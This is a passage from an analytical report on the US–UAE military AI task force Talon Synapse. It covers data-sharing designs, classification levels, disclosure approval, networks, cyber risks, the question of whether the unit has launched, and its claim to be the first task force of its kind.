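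The alternative is to keep the secrets outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a secure library, then gives the relevant passages to an ordinary language model, which uses them to write an answer. Secure versions can delete the question and answer when the session ends. The system would search a library of releasable reports for an Emirati officer, and could also search other libraries for an American. Both officers could use the same model because it wasn't trained on any of the secrets.

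This seems clearly the better design for a joint team, but it relies on correct labels. A wrong label can hide a useful report or expose a secret one. Even with correct labels, an answer can reveal more than any one of its sources. Ten releasable reports about fuel deliveries might together show where a fleet is going, and no disclosure officer would have reviewed the combination. The system also cannot stop an American from copying an answer based on restricted reports into a chat with Emirati colleagues.

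Export law also complicates sharing. The July 2026 rule made it easier to share controlled technology with Emirati government agencies, but it did not ease the sharing of classified information or items on the State Department's munitions list. A commercial chatbot with a secure library attached is unlikely to be on that list, but a model tuned to recognise a particular missile from classified radar data might be.

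Instead of handing over the model, American staff could run it on their own servers and let Emirati users send it questions. They could then watch for misuse and cut off access. The UAE would get a service it could neither inspect nor keep, which it may find hard to accept given how heavily it is spending on its own AI industry.

### What the two countries could share, and at what level

A former senior defence official put a series of questions about the task force to DefenseScoop, and CENTCOM's release answers none of them. Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM announces US-UAE task force on AI* also quoted an anonymous former senior defence official, in nearly the same words, so the two articles probably have one critic between them. The official first wanted to know what the two countries could share and at what classification level. There are roughly three possibilities:

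| Level of work | What the team could use | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Commercial satellite images, ship broadcasts, some cyber-threat data | Quick to start, and ordinary commercial software would do | Leaves out most military sensors |
| Secret, releasable to the UAE | Selected radar tracks, missile warnings and military images | Suits all three jobs | Needs a shared secure network and many release decisions |
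| Top Secret | Intercepts and reports from agents | The most revealing intelligence | A leak could cost lives or ruin an expensive collection system |

The American military already has a precedent for the first option. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal chatbot service, handled only unclassified work when German described it in April 2026, yet more than a million people had used it. But even unclassified material can be hard to share. One foreign intelligence official told Byman about seeing controlled unclassified information with a NOFORN label.

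The team looks unlikely to do Top Secret work, at least routinely. The United States shares classified information most closely with its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that has had over 70 years to build trust. It also recently organised a 14-country group for sharing at the Secret level, which includes Japan and several European countries but not the UAE.

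The middle option has good precedents in CENTCOM's region. In 2024 CENTCOM shared information on Iranian ballistic missiles to help Israel defeat two attacks. In December 2025 it opened a joint air-defence command post with Bahrain (CENTCOM, 2025), and the Department of War described an air-defence cell in Qatar where American and regional officers would share threat warnings. These arrangements don't prove that the same countries share the data needed to build AI. A warning can be useful without revealing which sensor produced it, but engineers usually need the sensor's recordings to improve the warning software. A sensible compromise would be to share warnings at the Secret level and train software mainly on Emirati or unclassified recordings.

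### Who would approve it

Sending every request back to the agency that produced the information is the safest way to protect American secrets, because its staff know best how much harm a leak would do. It is also the slowest way, and it lets many people block a release. One foreign intelligence officer told Byman that a four-star general can order everything released, but "some guy in tennis shoes" in another agency can then stop it over a missing label. Junior officials risk punishment for sharing too much but seldom for sharing too little, so they have good reason to mark information NOFORN. Cooper's support for the task force may therefore achieve less than his rank suggests.

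CENTCOM could instead give a disclosure officer in Abu Dhabi written authority over agreed types of data. This would be faster, and interviewees told Byman that American facilities abroad tend to share better because fewer offices are involved and the staff see the consequences of not sharing. But a single overworked or overly friendly officer could release too much.

U.S. Forces Japan divides responsibility for disclosure. Its instruction created a Foreign Disclosure Council, reorganised a disclosure board and set procedures for foreign liaison officers. Talon Synapse, with a team of 20, hardly needs its own council. The best arrangement seems to be a local officer for routine releases and a board at CENTCOM for new kinds of data or any transfer of a model, provided the board meets often enough.

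The UAE needs an approval system too. Its air force, intelligence services and state companies may each guard their data separately, and if they do, American permission alone won't be enough for the team to share data. Japan has a similar problem, with five major intelligence agencies that often don't share with one another and that each have their own relationship with Washington. Tahnoon's authority over national security might make sharing easier in Abu Dhabi than in Tokyo, though that is a guess.

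### Which networks the team would use

The Pentagon could give Emirati staff limited access to an American secret network, as it has for some British and Australian users. This would put them close to useful data and software, but it would require strict controls to keep them away from everything else. Washington also reserves such access for unusually close allies.

CENTCOM could also use one of its existing partner networks. *Mission Partner Environment*, a CENTCOM briefing by Kortabani, counted 12 separate networks for releasable information. Data could move up and down within each network but not between them. A March 2020 Pentagon memorandum had clarified that all networks for releasable Secret information belonged to the same security domain, which removed one objection to connecting them. A separate network limits the damage from a breach but can leave the radar data on one system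 and the AI software on another.

A new network for the UAE alone would suit the team's exact needs but would add a thirteenth system to that count. It would make sense for a small trial but would be inconvenient if Bahrain or Saudi Arabia wanted to join later.

The Pentagon wants to move away from separate networks. Its planned Coalition Information Environment would put partners on one shared system and apply security controls to each piece of data (ExecutiveGov, 2026). An Emirati and a Bahraini officer could log in to the same system and see different reports. This suits AI because search software can use the same controls. But a labelling mistake becomes more serious when there are fewer barriers between users.

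It may also take years. Defense One's *DOD’s IT agency zooms in on secret cloud for strategic partners* (2025) said outdated policies and the shifting relationships of military diplomacy made a shared classified cloud difficult. The work it described focused on the Indo-Pacific. In June 2026 officials were still discussing the change at a conference covered by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. One said of an incident still under investigation that "we have to assume there was a communication problem".

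An existing CENTCOM network is therefore the most practical place to start. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. Those agreements could give the American half of the team plenty of software, but CENTCOM would still have to get suitable models onto a network that Emiratis are allowed to use.

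### Protection from Iranian hackers

The former official called Iranian cyberattacks on the team's networks inevitable. Disconnecting the system from the internet would block many of them, but it would also slow software updates and make it harder to bring in live ship broadcasts or data from a power company. Engineers can use equipment that lets data flow in only one direction, but that data can still be false. For example, Iranian hackers might hide a drone by altering a radar feed, without stealing any files.

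The Pentagon plans to use zero-trust security for its shared coalition system. Every user and device must prove it is authorised to access each item it requests, so a stolen password exposes less of the network. Zero trust gives little protection when an authorised person makes a bad decision. Collins (2026), in *It’s 100 percent a national security threat*, reported in October that an Accenture contractor had connected an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to a secure Pentagon network and then sent data to a high-risk website. A team set up to try new AI tools quickly would often be tempted to take similar risks.

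The simplest protection may be to limit what the team could leak, by keeping libraries small and storage periods short and allowing no agent to send data outside. This would frustrate engineers who want as much data as possible, but it would also limit the harm from human spies, who have caused many of the worst failures in American partnerships. Russia penetrated Poland's security services several times after the Cold War, and all five members of the Five Eyes have had serious lapses. The United States is also a risk to its partners. Leaks in 2017, for example, exposed British intelligence. In almost all the cases Byman examined, cooperation recovered in the long term.

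The two governments already have a channel for some of these safeguards. GovConExec's *US, UAE Sign Technological Security Agreement at Annual Military Dialogue* described a plan for the Pentagon's technology-security office to help the UAE protect sensitive military technology, including US technology. CENTCOM could build on this plan, but it is meant for guarding equipment and would need additions to cover models and data.

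### What the UAE would get in return

The United States would fairly clearly gain Emirati data and sources that CENTCOM might not otherwise have. The former official was less sure what the Emiratis would receive. The most obvious benefit would be earlier and better warning of Iranian attacks. Air and missile defence and the development of "emerging capabilities" were on the agenda when American and Emirati defence officials met in Abu Dhabi in September 2025, according to the Department of War's *U.S. and UAE Conduct 9th Joint Military Dialogue*.

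South Korea has long had a similar exchange with Washington. It supplies intelligence from human sources and receives the intercepted communications it lacks. The arrangement is useful to both but has made South Korea dependent. A 2016 study found that 85% of South Korea's intercepts and imagery on North Korea came from the United States. Some South Korean analysts suspect that Washington selects intelligence to influence their government's decisions, and Seoul has tried to develop its own sensors partly for that reason.

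The UAE might therefore want software that it can run and change without American help. Such software would be worth more to Abu Dhabi than a stream of warnings, and working on it would train Emirati engineers. But it would also be the hardest thing for Washington to take back after a quarrel, and American officials already worry about technology reaching China through the UAE. A reasonable compromise would be for Washington to give the UAE the code for tools built on unclassified data and keep control of anything that contains American secrets.

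Emirati officials have secrets to protect too. A non-US intelligence officer told Byman that smaller countries fear revealing their sources to the Americans, who might outbid them and recruit those sources. The UAE could respond by sharing conclusions but not raw data, which would leave the joint team with much less to work on.

If a model were trained on both countries' data, neither government could withdraw its contribution and leave the rest of the model intact, a problem that exchanging reports does not raise. The memorandum should therefore settle, before training begins, who owns the model, who may copy or retrain it, and whether the two governments must delete it when the task force ends.

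## Whether the task force has started work, and how it has been judged

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that the two governments have signed that memorandum. AGSI, a Washington think tank, wrote that Talon Synapse launched in late August. That is plausible, but neither CENTCOM nor the Emirati government is known to have confirmed it. AGSI's account of the preceding months also conflicts with what CENTCOM's spokesman said.

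### What happened in August

On 28 July, the day of the announcement, Hawkins told DefenseScoop that the memorandum was the first step in launching the task force and that CENTCOM hoped to sign it "in the weeks ahead". Because he was speaking for one of the two parties that day, his account is the best evidence of the task force's status at the time.

Cooper soon had a good opportunity to sign the memorandum, when he met civilian and military leaders in the UAE during a 10-day trip through six countries that ended on 15 August. CENTCOM (2026) described the trip in some detail, including a change of command in Jordan and a visit to an aircraft carrier, but did not mention a signing or the task force. This is only weak evidence that nothing was signed, because less senior officials could have signed without a ceremony.

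About a week later the task force was in the news again. Express News' *US and UAE announce the establishment of a military AI task force* (2026), an Urdu report from Pakistan dated 22 August, cited Emirati officials as saying that the unit would formally start work soon. A Gulf News article, which seems to have been published at about the same time, said the launch would come "in the coming weeks". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *US, UAE Expand Defense Partnership With New AI Task Force*, which appeared no later than 26 August, gave the same timing. It also reported that the two countries "have established" the task force, evidently in the sense that they had agreed to create it.

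These reports are poor evidence of the unit's status in August. CENTCOM's July release said the meetings with AI industry leaders took place "last month", meaning June. Gulf News repeated "last month" in an August article, where it would mean July. It probably also copied "in the coming weeks" from the release.

The Urdu report is more interesting because it attributes its information to Emirati officials, who have otherwise said almost nothing. All its details were already in the July release, but a new statement from Abu Dhabi would explain why several outlets covered a story that was nearly a month old. No such statement has turned up. If Emirati officials did speak on 21 or 22 August, the task force had not yet launched then.

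AGSI's article, published by 9 September, is the only source found that describes the task force as already launched. AGSI also wrote that the agreement behind the unit "was finalized in June". The memorandum can't have been finalized then, because Hawkins was still hoping to sign it at the end of July. AGSI may have meant an agreement in principle, reached when CENTCOM's staff visited the region in June, or it may have assumed that the visit produced an agreement.

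The August date is easier to believe because it fits CENTCOM's timetable. But AGSI gave no source for it, and its article contains mistakes elsewhere. It calls Cooper a vice admiral, the rank he held before he took over CENTCOM, and it gives the wrong month for the approval of G42's chips. An analyst writing in early September could also have read that a launch was due within weeks and assumed it had happened.

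The *Public Releases* list on CENTCOM's website shows no launch notice for Talon Synapse up to 1 September. CENTCOM used the list in August to announce three changes of command and another new task force, so one would expect the launch of Talon Synapse to appear there too, especially as Cooper had called the task force a "historic milestone". However, the list has no releases of any kind between 15 August and 1 September, so a launch in late August might not have been listed. Cooper did give a video update on 27 August, which CENTCOM captioned as covering "ongoing missions in the Middle East".

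### Since September

There are no known reports in English or Arabic of a signing, an opening ceremony, a named commander, a contract or a first project. By contrast, when Cooper set up his first technology task force, Task Force 59, in September 2021, he held a ceremony at its headquarters in Bahrain and appointed Captain Michael Brasseur, an expert in maritime robotics, as its first commodore, according to Binnie's *5th Fleet sets up task force to integrate AI and unmanned assets*.

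The war is a good reason for more discretion this time. Iran had threatened a planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and a photograph of the team outside its office would help Iranian planners. But CENTCOM had already published the unit's name, size, city and purpose, so it could have confirmed the launch in one sentence without revealing much more.

The unit has probably begun some work. Twenty specialists can plan, choose software and test it on commercial data before anyone signs a memorandum, and both governments would be embarrassed if a project they publicised came to nothing. A formal launch also seems more likely than not, given the timetable and AGSI's report. There is much less reason to think the team has put a tool into daily use.

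CENTCOM's Rapid Employment Joint Task Force aimed to get new equipment to troops within 60 days. CENTCOM has not said that Talon Synapse has the same goal, but if it does, and if it launched at the end of August, its first product would have been due around the end of October. The lack of any public product by December is only a slightly bad sign, because software on a classified network could be in use for years without outsiders noticing.

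### In what sense it is the first

CENTCOM called Talon Synapse the "first bilateral task force" created to speed up work on military AI. Earlier arrangements met two of the three conditions in this claim (two countries, a task force, and AI as the main purpose), but none of the best-known ones met all three.

The Pentagon started the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 with a dozen other countries, including Britain, Japan and Israel. Its members meet to discuss matters such as ethics, data and how to introduce AI into their armed forces. They have no joint team that builds or installs software.

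AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has done more practical work. At a trial in Britain in April 2023, the three countries flew drones together, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them mid-flight. The US Air Force has also tested AI with Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a series of 2025 experiments on whether AI could improve decisions in battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight.

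The best counterexample to CENTCOM's claim is a 2021 demonstration in which British and American military research laboratories showed that they could jointly develop, train and deploy machine-learning algorithms for their armed forces. The work was bilateral and was meant to speed up military AI, so CENTCOM's claim holds only because this was a research programme rather than a task force.

Bilateral military units were not new to CENTCOM's region either. The Department of War lists the opening of a US–Bahrain air defence command post on 1 December 2025.

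| Earlier arrangement | Only two countries | Standing military unit | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Partnership for Defense, 2020 | No | No | Yes |
| Task Force 59, 2021 | No, American | Yes | Partly, with uncrewed systems |
| US–UK laboratory programme, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUKUS trial, 2023 | No, three | No | Yes, with autonomy |
| US Air Force experiments with Canada and Britain, 2025 | No, three | No | Yes |
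| US–Bahrain command post, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

The claim therefore holds in a narrow sense, since Talon Synapse seems to be the first publicly announced military unit that two countries would staff together mainly to work on AI. Until someone confirms the launch, it is safer to call it the first such unit announced than the first to operate. The Emirati embassy's version, "world's first", is harder to check because it also covers every other pair of countries, some of which may cooperate in secret.

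Being first in this sense is weak evidence of how close the two countries are. American and British engineers had been training algorithms together for about five years, without needing a task force, when CENTCOM made its announcement. The UAE was not a founding member of the AI Partnership for Defense and does not belong to AUKUS. The task force may partly be a way to work with a partner outside the groups in which the United States develops military AI with its closest allies.

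### Task Force Falcon Strike

Sixteen days after announcing Talon Synapse, CENTCOM announced Task Force Falcon Strike, which it also called a first. American and partner personnel in this multinational unit would together operate one-way attack drones that travel in the air, on the sea and underwater, according to CENTCOM (2026).

Falcon Strike grows out of Task Force Scorpion Strike, the American drone squadron formed in 2025. Special Operations Command Central (SOCCENT), which plans and carries out special operations in CENTCOM's region, launched that squadron, and its personnel will lead Falcon Strike's staff of Americans and regional representatives. SOCCENT is based at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa. CENTCOM did not give a separate location for Falcon Strike, so the staff could work in Tampa, the Middle East or both. The day after the announcement, Rear Admiral Thomas Donovan took command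 of SOCCENT from Major General Jasper Jeffers.

CENTCOM adds partners to Falcon Strike one at a time. It consults a government, sends an official invitation and expects the unit to grow as countries formally accept. As of 13 August, CENTCOM had begun this process but had not set a deadline or named any country that had been invited or joined. Talon Synapse started with one partner, the UAE, and CENTCOM has not described any way for a third country to join.

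Talon Synapse had a partner, a city and a rough headcount, but no known parent unit or product. Falcon Strike had no named partners, but it did have a parent organisation, experienced staff and weapons already used in combat. It looks easier to start, because SOCCENT can expand an existing American squadron while it waits for partners. Talon Synapse, as a joint AI team, can't do much of its intended work until Emirati staff arrive and officials agree on what those staff may see.

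However, Talon Synapse may be politically easier for a Gulf government to join than the attack-drone force. Publicly joining the drone force would announce a country's readiness to strike, and the Emirati government has been reluctant to discuss its own reported attacks on Iran. A team that protects power stations and monitors shipping is much less provocative. That could be one reason the AI announcement names the UAE while the drone announcement names no partner.

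AGSI reported a launch in August, but "launch" can be used loosely. In its headline about Falcon Strike, CENTCOM wrote that it "launches" the drone task force, but its first sentence described only "efforts to establish" one. If AGSI used the word as loosely, Talon Synapse could have "launched" before any of its staff had started work in Abu Dhabi.

### Part of a larger design

AGSI gives the most ambitious account of why the unit matters, arguing that Talon Synapse, Task Force 59 and the Space Force's command for the region form an "integrated operational architecture". Drones and uncrewed boats collect large amounts of data, AI processes it quickly, and satellites provide the communications and navigation that both depend on. AGSI sees the combination as more important than any one technology or unit, and says it adds to the power of conventional ships and aircraft without replacing them.

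This is a convincing description of how CENTCOM wants to fight. It also shows that 20 people can be enough to matter, since the Space Force's regional command supports operations across the Middle East with only about 28 specialists. But those specialists can use satellites and ground stations that thousands of other people operate. Talon Synapse would need similar support through software, secure networks and permission to use other agencies' data, and CENTCOM has not announced any of these for it.

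AGSI cites the war with Iran as evidence that the design works, because CENTCOM used AI there to combine intelligence and speed up targeting. But Maven and other American systems did that before CENTCOM announced the joint team, and the architecture would still function if Talon Synapse never opened. The team could add Emirati data, Emirati expertise and a way to get American software to Emirati forces, so its value depends on how much the two countries are willing to share.

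### A "splash announcement"?

The former senior defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop was "a bit skeptical" and wondered whether CENTCOM had made a "splash announcement for signaling purposes". The official found the description of the team's work "unusually broad" and wanted to see tools in wide use, with dates. But the official called the partnership good in principle and thought that such partnerships generally offer the American military promising benefits, especially with a country under daily threat from Iran.

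The official is anonymous, so readers can't tell what experience or interests shaped the remark. Still, it has held up well. CENTCOM has not publicly provided what the official asked for, and the silence since September is roughly what one would expect if the announcement had been the main point. One would also expect silence from a small intelligence project in wartime, so it only modestly supports the sceptical view.

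Even as a signal, the public promise to put American specialists in Abu Dhabi during a war offers some reassurance to the UAE, which has no defence treaty with the United States. UAE Preferred, the Emirati embassy's website, also treats the unit as a signal, calling it "a precise measure of where the bilateral relationship stands". It is hardly precise, since nobody outside the two governments knows how many Americans have arrived or what they may share. The reassurance will fade if nothing visible follows.

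Much of the other reaction offers little information about the unit. *美国与阿联酋将成立首个双边军事人工智能特遣队* (2026), published by the Beijing news site Qianlong within hours of the announcement, carried a Chinese state television report on it. The report repeated the main facts without comment, so it is not evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. The critics in Congress whom DefenseScoop mentioned objected to the easing of export controls, not to Talon Synapse.

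A new Emirati company's later plans affect how much the unit would be worth to Abu Dhabi. In late November the company, defenseAI, promised a "unified operational picture" of the battlefield, according to The National's *UAE's defenseAI pledges 'unified operational picture' on the battlefield* (2026). The newspaper linked the company's own defence management systems to a push for AI sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The company also says its software can support operations that can't rely on a single network or location, which would be useful in a country under missile attack.

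This is close to the kind of software a joint team might assemble. If defenseAI's products work, the UAE will need less American help to combine its own radar, drone and satellite data. It would still want warnings from American sensors that it can't replace, and an American team in Abu Dhabi could help connect those warnings to Emirati systems. The company could then supply Talon Synapse, or make the task force less important to the UAE.
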